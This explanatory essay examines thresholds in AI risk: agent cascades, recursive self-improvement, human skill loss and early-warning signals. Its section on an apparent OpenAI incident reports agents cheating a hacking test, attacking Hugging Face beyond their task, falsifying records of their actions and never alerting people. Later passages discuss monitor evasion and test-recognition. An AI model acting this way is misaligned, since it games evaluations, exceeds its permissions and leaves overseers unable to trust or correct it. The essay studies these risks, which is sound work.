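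*The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) had already connected sudden learning with percolation, on a more abstract graph. The graph's nodes are the algorithms that a neural network could carry out internally, and training moves the network from one to another. A larger network can express more algorithms, so on this account a route to a good one can appear as networks grow. The framework is theoretical and uses simplified rates for the moves between algorithms. Lubana and colleagues went further by deriving a numerical prediction and testing it. But their test used an artificial language with a known structure, and they left open whether researchers could identify such structures in ordinary language models and predict when their skills appear.

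### Cascades among language-model agents

In a group of AI systems, the nodes are the systems and the links are the channels through which behaviour can spread. Suppose 10,000 agents each exchange messages with 20 others at random, and a behaviour has a 4% chance of passing along any one link. Each agent then has an average of 0.8 links that pass the behaviour on, and a behaviour that starts in one agent reaches about five agents in total, on average. If the probability rises to 6%, the average number of these links becomes 1.2, and the behaviour has a 31% chance of reaching about 3,100 agents. Giving each agent ten more contacts would have the same effect, even if the probability stayed at 4%.

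This calculation assumes that behaviour spreads like an infection, which a single contact can pass on. Language-model agents may respond differently. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how an agent's likelihood of adopting a claim changed with the number of peers endorsing it. The likelihood followed an S-shaped curve, with a threshold that depended on the claim's plausibility, its source's reliability and the agent's disposition. Banerjee and Moghaddas suggest that all three reflect how well the claim fits with what the agent already believes.

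In complex contagion, an agent may need to hear the same claim from several peers before adopting it. This changes which networks are vulnerable. In a clustered network, an agent's contacts are often in contact with each other. Many of these links don't help an infection spread, because they lead back to agents it has already reached. But they do help a claim that needs several endorsements, because a few neighbours who adopt it can together persuade the next one. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that claims spread further among agents in clustered networks than in random ones.

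More links can also stop a cascade. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies nodes that adopt a behaviour once a certain share of their neighbours has done so. If that share is a quarter, a single adopter can trigger adoption only in neighbours with four links or fewer. It can set off a large cascade only if such nodes form a large connected cluster among themselves, which is percolation within a subset of the network. In a random network, this condition holds at this threshold when the mean degree is between about 1.1 and 3.9. Below this range there are too few links, and above it most nodes have so many neighbours that one adopter makes little difference. Near the upper end, large cascades are rare but reach almost the whole network when they happen, so a long period without one is poor evidence of safety.

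Banerjee and Moghaddas report a similar cascade window in their groups of agents. They also found that a consensus was far harder to remove than to establish. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how an S-shaped response can cause this. Suppose every agent sees all the others and endorses a claim with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − θ))). Here x is the share of agents that endorse the claim, and θ is the share at which an agent is equally likely to endorse it or not. As the claim slowly becomes more plausible, θ falls. Endorsement rises gradually to about 11%, then jumps to nearly 100% as θ drops below 32%. If the claim then becomes slightly less plausible, endorsement stays high. It collapses only when θ rises above 68%.

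That leap is discontinuous, unlike the growth of the largest cluster in a random network. It comes from how the agents respond to each other, and it occurs even though the links between them never change.

Shared habits can tip in a similar way. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites an experiment by Ashery and colleagues (2025) in which groups of language-model agents formed shared conventions without being told to. A committed minority of agents that stuck to a different convention could then bring the whole group over to it. The 2026 paper cautions that simulations with language models are still unreliable, because the agents behave inconsistently and have biases. These experiments concern claims and conventions, and agents might be more reluctant to copy an act they recognise as forbidden.

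### The message board and the attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident shows what agents did when the act was forbidden. OpenAI's technical report traces the agents' communication back to May 2026, when an agent that lacked a file for a training task left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board that nobody had planned. Security staff found the board while investigating an alert in late June, but decided they didn't have to stop the agents. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI replaced the service that held the messages. On July 8, agents based on a model that had trained while the earlier board existed found a new way to leave notes.

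Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them used the new board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

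Most of the agents on the board were trying to cheat on the test. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face's systems to try to find out how the scoring worked. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

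### A threshold or a shared channel?

The incident differs from percolation because a message board has no critical number of links at which small clusters join into a large one, even though separate agents became connected and then acted as a group. When links are added at random among 1,200 nodes, a large cluster starts to form at about 600 links. On a message board, every reader can receive messages from every writer, so the first 53 agents to post already formed 1,378 possible pairs, and 1,200 agents formed about 720,000. The agents on the board were a single connected group from the start, and the group grew by one whenever another agent found the board.

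The group's growth doesn't suggest a threshold either. After three hours, 53 agents had posted messages, and after six hours 76 had, so growth slowed after the first three hours. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further sets of agents on July 10 and 11. The size of the group seems to have depended mainly on how many agents were running and how many of them looked for help. Most agents never joined the group. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, about 6% of them used the board.

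Participation in the attack did rise abruptly. On the morning of July 11, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved. One agent then found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and another confirmed that it worked and posted the details. Within hours, over 90% were involved. The agents had already been in contact for more than two days, so new links between them cannot explain the increase.

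A better explanation is that the same news reached many similar agents at once and made the attack look more useful to them. About 95% of the agents were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it classified 97 of them as wanting information about the scoring or access to it. If many agents have almost the same threshold for acting, a single discovery can lead nearly all of them to act.

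Agents may also have influenced each other, as in complex contagion. Of the same 100 agents, 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, and 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent. One agent justified continuing partly by noting that its peers were doing the same. Peer influence cannot be separated from the effect of news about the discovery in these records, because the attack became more promising and more popular at the same time. An experiment could separate them by telling some agents only about the discovery and others only how many peers had joined.

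Another behaviour spread far less widely on the same board. At least three agents found ways to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, but other agents didn't adopt them. A similar method spread after an agent posted it with ready-to-use instructions, and about 7% of the agents in the records came to use such methods. Since both behaviours could spread through the same board, the gap between 7% and more than 90% probably reflects how useful and risky each seemed to the agents. Agents could also restrain each other through the board. When one asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, another objected on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea.

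None of the 1,200 agents tried to alert people. If each had independently had a 1% chance of trying, the chance that none would try was about 1 in 170,000. So either the chance was much lower than 1%, or the agents all failed for the same reasons. Some said they had no way to report what they saw, and others said that reporting wasn't their task.

These findings have some weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of most actions, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the records. They caught it making errors and could not rule out deception. The figure of 700 participants comes from one of these automated classifications. But moderate errors would not change the main finding that the agents were connected well before most of them joined the attack.

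Percolation therefore remains an analogy for this incident. To test it as a model, researchers could give each agent a few private contacts instead of a shared board, vary the number of contacts, and record how far a behaviour spreads from one agent. If percolation fits, the spread should stay small until each agent passes the behaviour on to about one other agent on average, and then grow rapidly.

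How people could stop the spread also depends on whether the agents are connected by a board or a random network. People would have to cut about half the links in a random network with a mean degree of 2 to break it up. They would only have to close a board to disconnect its users, provided the agents have no other channel. OpenAI in effect did this on July 6, when it replaced the service and erased the old messages, but the agents had a new board two days later.

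## Feedback that crosses a critical value

A behaviour can spread through a random network of agents once each agent passes it on to more than one other agent on average. AI progress could have a similar threshold, because better AI helps researchers build the next AI. Feedback can also give a system two stable states, so that a small push moves it from one to the other and removing the push doesn't bring it back. People might lose skills in this way if they come to rely on AI.

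### How amplification grows

Suppose each unit of progress leads to k further units in the next round. As with the average reach in a random network below its threshold, the total from one unit is finite if k, the reproduction number, is below 1:

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k).

| k | Total progress from one unit | Rounds needed for 90% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 230 |
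| 1 or more | No limit | – |

Amplification becomes large well below the threshold, which could serve as a warning. If k starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 a year, the total effect of one improvement goes from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10, and k reaches 1 a year later. Anyone who could measure this total would see it increase fivefold before growth became self-sustaining.

In practice, only the later rounds would show whether k is just below or just above 1, because the two look alike at first, as in a nuclear pile. After ten rounds, the total is 9.6 if k is 0.99 and 10.5 if k is 1.01. There would also be no warning beforehand if one new model raised k from 0.5 to 1.2.

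### AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement is feedback in which AI helps to improve AI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would certainly set off an "intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that even full automation of AI research might not cause one, because each new idea may be harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on whether improvements in AI speed up research more than the growing difficulty slows it.

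Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this balance as a reproduction number:

R = χa/σ.

Here, a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder as AI improves. For example, if a small gain could raise later productivity by 6%, half of that benefit reaches the next system, and the same gain makes further progress 2% harder, R is 1.5.

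If everything else stays constant, progress speeds up as AI improves when R is above 1 and slows down when R is below 1. Extra money or researchers make progress faster without changing R in the basic model, so fast progress doesn't prove that R is above 1. The crossing is also hard to see because a small lead grows very slowly at first. The length of the development cycle limits this growth, because a small lead can multiply by at most R in each cycle, however fast the research. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the lead can grow at most 2.25-fold a year.

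To illustrate the model, Burtsev puts today's AI at 0, AGI at 0.5, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at 0.8, and the limit of current research methods at 1. Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years, a figure Burtsev chose to match expert surveys. The four scenarios differ only in a, the strength of the feedback. The values of R below follow from Burtsev's equations.

| Strength of feedback (a) | R today | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
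|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The two fastest scenarios start with R already above the threshold of 1. R crosses 1 only in the scenario where a is 3, and the crossing causes no sudden change. Progress stays close to its starting speed until AGI instead of slowing down. If a were 2.8, R would never reach 1, but a rough calculation that ignores the delay between cycles suggests that AGI would arrive only about six months later and superintelligence about two years later. Although the strength of the feedback matters a great deal in this model, it makes very little difference whether R is just above or just below 1.

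R also can't stay above 1 indefinitely with current methods, because further progress becomes harder as AI approaches their limit. R falls below 1 at a capability of 0.30 when a is 3, 0.67 when a is 6 and 0.87 when a is 15. In the last case, AI reaches superintelligence before the acceleration ends, but only because Burtsev set that threshold at 0.8. A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

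A shortage of computers could slow even the fastest scenario. Suppose superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the world has twice what AGI needs when AGI arrives. If capacity then grows by about 28% a year, as Burtsev assumes, building enough would take about 16 years, although the software could be ready in five months. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, a recent rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it would take just over three years.

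### How strong the feedback is now

Burtsev says that no direct measurements exist for the main parameters, and that the scenarios are not forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues use existing data to make a rough estimate. They ask when AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computers stayed the same. Their answer uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Progress speeds up if the product of three numbers is above 1:

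- The return to research is how fast algorithms become more efficient relative to the growth in research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so this number is about 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. This means that AI gains 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.
- The response of research to capability is how much one more index point raises research productivity. Hardly any direct evidence exists for this number.

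The product exceeds 1 only if each index point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive by the time of Claude Mythos Preview, up from little or no clear benefit in early 2025. The index rose by 16 points over the same period, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over 16 points.

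A gain of 9% per point would make the product about 0.56. By the amplification formula, the feedback would then make progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without it, so the feedback would be substantial but not self-sustaining. The product plays the same role as Burtsev's R, so this estimate lies between the starting values of the two slowest scenarios with feedback.

The conclusion is sensitive to old and uncertain data. Cunningham and colleagues take the threefold growth in efficiency from a 2024 study, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth. If that estimate is right and research effort still tripled each year, the required gain falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the required gain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal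 coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The average can also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold productivity gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the gain per point would already be above 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is probably getting stronger. For instance, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

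Even self-sustaining acceleration might be temporary, because AI is likely to improve some parts of AI development more than others. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that each use half of the computing power. If one of them came to need almost no computing power, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other. AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as fast at other work.

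Other kinds of feedback could make up for a weak research loop. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more computers and data, though this takes longer. Improvements also spread between companies. In Burtsev's model, if each of three companies has an R of 0.6 from its own work and gains another 0.25 from each of the other two, the group has an R of 1.1. Each company could then correctly find that its own research was not self-sustaining, even though the industry's research as a whole was.

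AI Impacts was unconvinced by the older argument for an intelligence explosion because positive feedback is common but rarely goes fast and far enough to dominate. It said quantitative models showing very fast growth could change its mind. The two models from 2026 don't yet provide that evidence, because Burtsev's fast scenarios depend on values chosen for illustration, and Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate is below the threshold.

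### Humans and chimpanzees

Some people expect a threshold in intelligence itself, apart from AI's effect on research. Their main evidence is the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains differ mostly in size. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* adds that people have no extra brain module for engineering.

The page suggests that the cause of the gap may have been language, abstract thought or a set of abilities that all had to be good enough. But it also says that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. AI systems could instead lack something that early humans already had, such as good long-term memory.

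A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is also a small difference by AI standards. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. That is an increase of about 1,200-fold in four years, or roughly one quadrupling every ten months, so AI could pass through a comparable range quickly. But none of those five or so quadruplings opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. If there is a threshold, size alone probably doesn't determine where it is.

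Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an influential reply in 2018. Richard Ngo quotes it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and calls it the changing selection pressures argument. Like AI Impacts, Christiano starts from the premise that evolution was not selecting for such achievements. Simple changes could therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology, science and culture, but there was little selection pressure for those changes. Once evolution began to favour such abilities, our ancestors improved quickly.

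*Changing selection pressures argument*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, explains why this might not happen with AI. Developers have always wanted systems with useful abilities, such as scientific skill, so what they select for will not change in the same way. They should find the simple improvements early, so progress should be more gradual.

AI Impacts makes the related prediction that selecting for human-like success from the beginning could probably produce agents that had chimpanzee-sized brains and were like humans but somewhat less capable. AI Impacts would find the threshold argument more convincing if individual humans were far better than apes at something evolution had plausibly been favouring. Researchers would also have to show that individual ability explains human success better than sharing discoveries does.

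A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* thinks simple changes could obviously have improved chimpanzees, since humans evolved. The chance of a large unexpected gain in AI depends on whether developers would overlook similar changes, which they sometimes seem to do for a while. For example, models could do far longer sums once developers had trained them to write out their reasoning. Christiano's reply therefore suggests that such a gain is less likely but doesn't rule it out.

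Another explanation for the human lead is culture. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that each individual starts learning almost from scratch and loses most of what it learned when it dies. Once people could pass on their knowledge, each generation could build on the last. Pope considers this a poor guide to AI because AI training doesn't use a long series of learners that each start from scratch.

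A simple calculation shows how much culture could matter. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a share k of everything it knows. Total knowledge then settles at 1/(1 − k) units. If better teaching raises k from 50% to 99%, people eventually know 50 times as much, even if no individual is cleverer. The gap between humans and chimpanzees may therefore be evidence of strong feedback rather than a special level of intelligence. AI could still go through a similar change if AI systems began to produce much of the knowledge that later systems learn from.

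### Two stable states

Some feedback keeps a system where it is until the pressure for change becomes too great. The equation

dx/dt = r + x − x³

is a standard example. Here x is the state of the system, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and r is an outside pressure. When r is 0, the system can rest at −1 or 1. It can also balance at 0, but the slightest push sends it to one side or the other.

Suppose the system starts at −1 and r slowly increases. The lower stable state moves up gradually, to about −0.58, and vanishes when r reaches 0.385. The system then moves to the upper state, at about 1.15. If r returns to 0, the system stays in the upper state, near 1. The upper state vanishes only when r falls below −0.385, and the system then returns to the lower state. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

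The move to the upper state can be slow. If r stops 0.01 above the critical value, the move takes about 24 units of time, most of it spent near the old state. If r stops only 0.001 above, it takes about 75 units. People can still reverse the change during this delay. If they bring r back to 0 before x rises above 0, the system returns to −1.

### Losing human skills

Oversight depends on people who can recognise an AI system's mistakes and do important work without it. If people lose these skills through lack of practice, they could lose control even if AI systems' goals stay the same. Two models from 2026 suggest that such a loss could have a threshold.

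Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, studies the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. People maintain this ability, z, by exploring, which includes diagnosing problems and testing alternatives. If AI provides the answers, people explore less. Let s be the amount of exploration, on a scale from 0 to 1. Battu's equation is

dz/dt = ηs z^γ (1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z.

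The first term is how fast exploration builds ability, and the second is how fast ability decays without exploration. The constants η and ρ set the speeds of learning and decay. Battu assumes γ is above 1, which makes a weak ability disproportionately hard to rebuild, for instance because few mentors are left. In an example with invented values, γ is 2, and raising AI use from 0 to its maximum of 1 reduces s from 0.85 to 0.25.

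| AI use | Stable level of ability | Level below which ability keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.583 | 50% | 50% |
| Above 0.583 | 0% | Any level |

Ability declines gradually as AI use increases, but once use exceeds 0.583, no positive level of ability is stable. Reducing use to 0.5 then lets ability recover only if it is still above 29%. Once ability falls below 5%, even giving up AI completely isn't enough, and people need retraining or other help to rebuild it.

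The collapse could take decades. In the same equation, ability takes about 50 years to fall from 95% to 5% if unused ability declines by about a tenth each year and AI use goes straight to its maximum. People might not notice the decline, because they could still do familiar work well. But in Battu's model, their chance of switching to a distant new way of working includes a factor that is squared when ability halves, so a factor of 10% becomes 1%.

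The threshold comes from the assumption that weak abilities are especially hard to rebuild. If γ were between 0 and 1, people would recover smoothly. An AI system could also increase exploration and strengthen users' ability if it first asked for their own diagnosis or suggested competing explanations for them to test.

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) look for a threshold in AI capability rather than in how much people use AI. In their model, people learn by practising and forget when they delegate to AI. They delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are delegating. AI capability is written as K, and at K = 1 AI matches human experts.

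The team simulated 100 people over 200 steps at different values of K. Average human capability stayed above 80% when K was below 0.80. It was 59% at 0.85, 16% at 0.90 and less than 5% at 0.95. The steepest drop came at about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other plausible settings. The team used test scores to place GPT-3.5 at 0.57, GPT-4 at 0.86 and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, at 0.96. By this measure, AI passed the critical value in 2023, although test scores may exaggerate how well AI does real work.

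The underlying equations have no bifurcation at 0.85. In them, a fully skilled society that doesn't delegate remains stable until K reaches 1, but random differences in the simulation push people into dependence earlier. The loss is also sudden only as K increases, not necessarily over time. At the team's estimated rates of forgetting, doctors performing colonoscopies who delegated fully would lose half their skill in about eight months, while airline pilots would take about 29 years.

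Park and colleagues call the loss nearly irreversible. In their model, people who have lost their skills don't regain them if AI gets worse. They keep delegating, because even a poor AI system is better than they are. They would recover if they stopped delegating completely. With a learning rate of 10% a year (an invented figure), capability would rise from zero to half its maximum in about 46 years. In Battu's model, by contrast, ability can keep falling even after people give up AI.

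Practice helps preserve human capability in the simulation. When K is 0.90, making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability, but the level is still only 31%, up from 16%. Raising the requirement to 40% of tasks brings it to 53%. Frequent AI failures have a similar effect because they force people to practise.

The evidence that unused skills fade is stronger than the evidence for a threshold. Park and colleagues set each rate of forgetting from a single observation, such as a 21% decline in how often doctors found growths without AI after they had used it for 12 weeks. They also fitted their model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a measure of delegation. The model fits well with only three parameters, but internet access is very different from handing work to AI, and other changes in schools could explain the decline in scores.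 They describe the critical value as a hypothesis from the model, not an established fact, and nobody has measured the threshold in Battu's model either.

Battu proposes an experiment that could detect hysteresis. Researchers would bring several groups to the same level of AI use, after having some of them use it much more heavily. They would then test everyone on unfamiliar problems without AI. If only present use mattered, the groups would do equally well. If the heavy users did worse and caught up only after retraining, that would be evidence that reducing AI use is not enough to restore lost skills.

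## Seeing a threshold before it is crossed

Battu's proposed experiment could show that a threshold exists, but only after some groups had crossed it. To prevent a loss of control, people would have to locate a threshold from measurements taken below it, and do so early enough to act.

### Lead time

Lead time is how long people can wait before they have to start responding. If x is the present level of a graded property, x₀ the threshold, v the rate of progress and R the time a response takes, the lead time is

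L = (x₀ − x)/v − R.

Suppose the best estimate puts a threshold four doublings of METR's time horizon above today's models, and a response takes nine months. If the horizon doubles every three months, which is close to the recent rate, models reach the threshold in 12 months and the lead time is three months. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, the lead time would be 19 months.

Uncertainty about when the threshold will be crossed can be much larger than the lead time. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from one to seven doublings away, or 3 to 21 months at the faster rate. A response that starts today then has a one-in-three chance of finishing too late. If people wait three months for better evidence, that chance rises to one in two. To be certain of finishing in time, they would have had to start six months ago. At the older rate, a response that starts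 today has only about a 5% chance of finishing too late.

A company can also lose its lead time if the transition falls between two model releases. Suppose an outcome goes from 10% to 90% likely as models rise from 160 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (invented values). The best score rises by about 15 points a year, so a company that releases two models a year gains about 7.5 points with each release. If one model scores 158 and the next 165.5, the outcome goes from about 1% to 98% likely in a single release. If the timing of releases is random relative to the transition, there is only a 53% chance that any model scores between 160 and 164.

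A developer who tests the second model before releasing it can still hold it back, but that doesn't help if the danger arises inside the company, for instance during training. Testing at several points during the run would reveal some of the missing intermediate steps.

### Computing the outcome from the input

The most direct method is to measure the gradually changing property and calculate when the outcome will change. *Early warning signals for critical transitions* (2011), a paper on predicting sudden shifts in complex systems such as lakes and coral reefs, describes prediction as straightforward with an accurate mathematical model of the system.

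A nuclear pile shows how well this can work. While k is below 1, each neutron from a steady source leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons. Suppose this total rises from 10 to 12.5, 16.7 and 25 as workers add layers of uranium. Its reciprocal falls by 0.02 with each layer, from 0.10 to 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. Two more layers would bring it to zero, and the pile would sustain its own reaction. The workers can locate the threshold without going near it because they know the formula and each layer has the same effect.

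For long tasks, the corresponding formula is p^n. Suppose a task needs 1,000 independent steps, and a system makes ten errors in a test of 10,000 single steps. Its estimated chance of completing the task is 37%. But the same system could easily have made seven errors or 13, which would have made the estimate 50% or 27%. Even with the right formula, predicting the outcome of a long task takes a great deal of data. And the evidence on self-conditioning and repeated failures shows that steps are often not independent.

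Without a formula, one could extrapolate from rare successes. Suppose three successive models succeed at a dangerous task in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of attempts. If the odds of success keep doubling with each model, the eighth model after these will succeed about half the time. But the success rate might instead level off at 5%, because some obstacle stops the other 95% of attempts however skilled the model is. The first three rates would then be about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.38%, and no practical number of trials would be enough to tell the two curves apart.

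Repeated observation can reveal thresholds that theory does not. The journalist Keith Kloor's *Just Before Collapse* (2009) describes a *Nature* paper from the same year by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, and quotes their view that researchers may discover where the thresholds are in systems whose transitions they can observe repeatedly, such as lakes. Chess is such a case, since computers overtook players of every strength in turn. The completion of a simulated cyberattack is another, because AISI can run the same test on every new model. A permanent loss of control could happen only once, so researchers can calibrate the curves for some of the factors that contribute to it, but not for the loss of control itself.

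### Slower recovery and larger swings

Scheffer and colleagues proposed a way to detect an approaching threshold in systems that nobody can model accurately. Near some bifurcations, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances because the force that returns it to its stable state weakens as that state gets closer to disappearing. Scientists call this critical slowing down. The effects of successive shocks then pile up, so the system fluctuates more. Each measurement also becomes more like the one before it, which is called an increase in autocorrelation.

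The equation dx/dt = r + x − x³ shows how these signals develop. Its lower stable state vanishes when the pressure r reaches 0.385. Near that state, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1. The following values assume small random shocks of constant strength.

| Pressure (r) | Recovery time | Variance compared with r = 0 | Autocorrelation after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 |
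| 0.30 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Most of the rise in variance comes close to the threshold. Nearly four-fifths of the way there, it has only a little more than doubled, which would be hard to notice in a short record.

The method has worked in at least one large experiment. Over three years, researchers gradually added top predators to a lake to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that the warning signals were evident more than a year before the food web finished changing. But *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that this signal gave no useful warning of colony collapse in bees.

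False alarms are common. Jäger and Füllsack (2019) point out in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* that some kinds of systems always produce these signals but never go through a critical transition. The signals can also come before gradual, harmless changes. In their review of the method, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) add that even a correct signal doesn't show when the transition will come or how large it will be. It therefore gives no value for x₀ − x, which the lead-time formula needs.

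Tests on past collapses can make the method look better than it is. Sometimes random disturbances push a system out of a state that is still stable. As it leaves, it moves a long way in one direction, which raises variance and autocorrelation. Researchers who study only systems that collapsed would count this as a successful warning, although no threshold was approaching. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) compares this to confusing the chance of the evidence given guilt with the chance of guilt given the evidence. If 5% of systems are near a threshold, and the signal appears in 80% of those and 20% of the rest, a system that shows the signal has only a 17% chance of being near a threshold.

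The signals can also be missing or reversed. Researchers may be measuring a part of the system that stays stable while another part approaches the threshold, so *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) warns against treating the absence of a signal as evidence of safety. In some systems, the range of conditions from which the system can recover shrinks while the force pulling it back to its stable state gets stronger. Variance and autocorrelation then fall before the shift, a pattern described in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019). A sudden shock, or pressure that rises faster than the system can adjust, may cause a shift without any slowing down beforehand. According to *Early warning signals* (2013), the first step is therefore to identify which kinds of systems should produce a signal.

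Of the mechanisms that could lead to a loss of control, feedback is the best candidate for early warning, because disturbances fade more slowly as the system nears the threshold. If each round of feedback multiplies a disturbance by k, the disturbance takes about seven rounds to shrink by half when k is 0.9, and 69 when k is 0.99. A company could look for this slowing in networks of AI agents by introducing a harmless message and measuring how long agents keep passing it on. The method is poorly suited to AI progress itself, because it needs a long record of one system under slowly changing conditions, and companies replace their models every few months.

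A decision threshold gives no such signal. If an AI system tries to take control only when its chance of success exceeds 60%, it complies at 59% just as it does at 20%. The system is only comparing two numbers, so there is no force returning it to compliance that could gradually weaken. Contests and long tasks also give no such signal if each attempt is independent of the last. Their outcomes may vary more when the chance of success is near 50%, but only because the variance of a success-or-failure outcome is highest there.

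### What observed misbehaviour predicts

Observed misbehaviour seems a more natural warning sign for AI. EleutherAI tested how useful this sign is in many random runs of its model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour. A run ends well if the uncooperative share stays below 10%. The test is whether observed misbehaviour at a given point is above or below today's level.

| When observers take the reading | Ends well if the reading is at or below today's level | Ends well if it is above |
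|---|---|---|
| No reading | 35% (all runs) | 35% (all runs) |
| AI labour equals human labour | 60% | 29% |
| AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

A high reading at parity, when AI and human labour are equal, is weak evidence of danger because it lowers the chance of a good outcome by only six percentage points. These percentages imply that only about a fifth of all runs have a low reading at parity, and that about two-thirds of the runs that end well have a high one. A government that treated every high reading as a sign of failure would raise many false alarms.

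The later reading is more informative, but waiting for it takes about a year under EleutherAI's central estimate of AI growth. The fastest failures come within five months of parity, so the later reading would arrive too late in some of the scenarios where it is most needed.

A low rate of observed misbehaviour can't prove that AI development is on a safe path. For every sampled path that ends well, EleutherAI found one that ends badly but whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. A high rate can be more conclusive. If observers find misbehaviour in 20% of AI work, the true share must be above 10%, provided their findings are correct. By the time of parity, about a third of all runs differ from every good path by more than a percentage point.

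In the model, uncooperative AI usually can't hide its growth completely, because it needs time to develop new ways of evading monitors and shows up in the data before then. A sudden rise therefore produces a visible hump. Even if monitors caught only a tenth of misbehaviour, their count would multiply if the true amount did.

A smooth rise in misbehaviour is easier to miss than a sudden one. In an example from EleutherAI, monitors catch only about 7% of misbehaviour, so they record a rate of 2.5% when the true figure is already near 40%. Uncooperative AI then takes over almost completely without any obvious change in the readings. EleutherAI considers a detection rate this low implausible today and uses the case only as an illustration.

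All these percentages depend on the model's uncertain parameters and on its assumption that evasion takes work. A system that recognises tests and simply behaves well during them might leave no hump.

One remedy is to keep old models and test them again with new methods. Suppose the original audit of a model found misbehaviour in 2% of tasks, and later audits of the same model found 3%, 3.6% and then 3.9%. If the figures are approaching 4%, the original audit caught about half of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI proposes that developers preserve models, audits and samples of the models' work so that researchers can make such comparisons. So far, newer audits keep finding more misbehaviour, so the true rate remains unknown even for old models.

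These estimates would always describe the past. EleutherAI suggests developers could reduce this problem by using older, better-understood systems to build new ones. But levelling off could also mean that auditors have stopped improving, or that a system has controlled which faults they find.

### How soon an observer could detect an explosion

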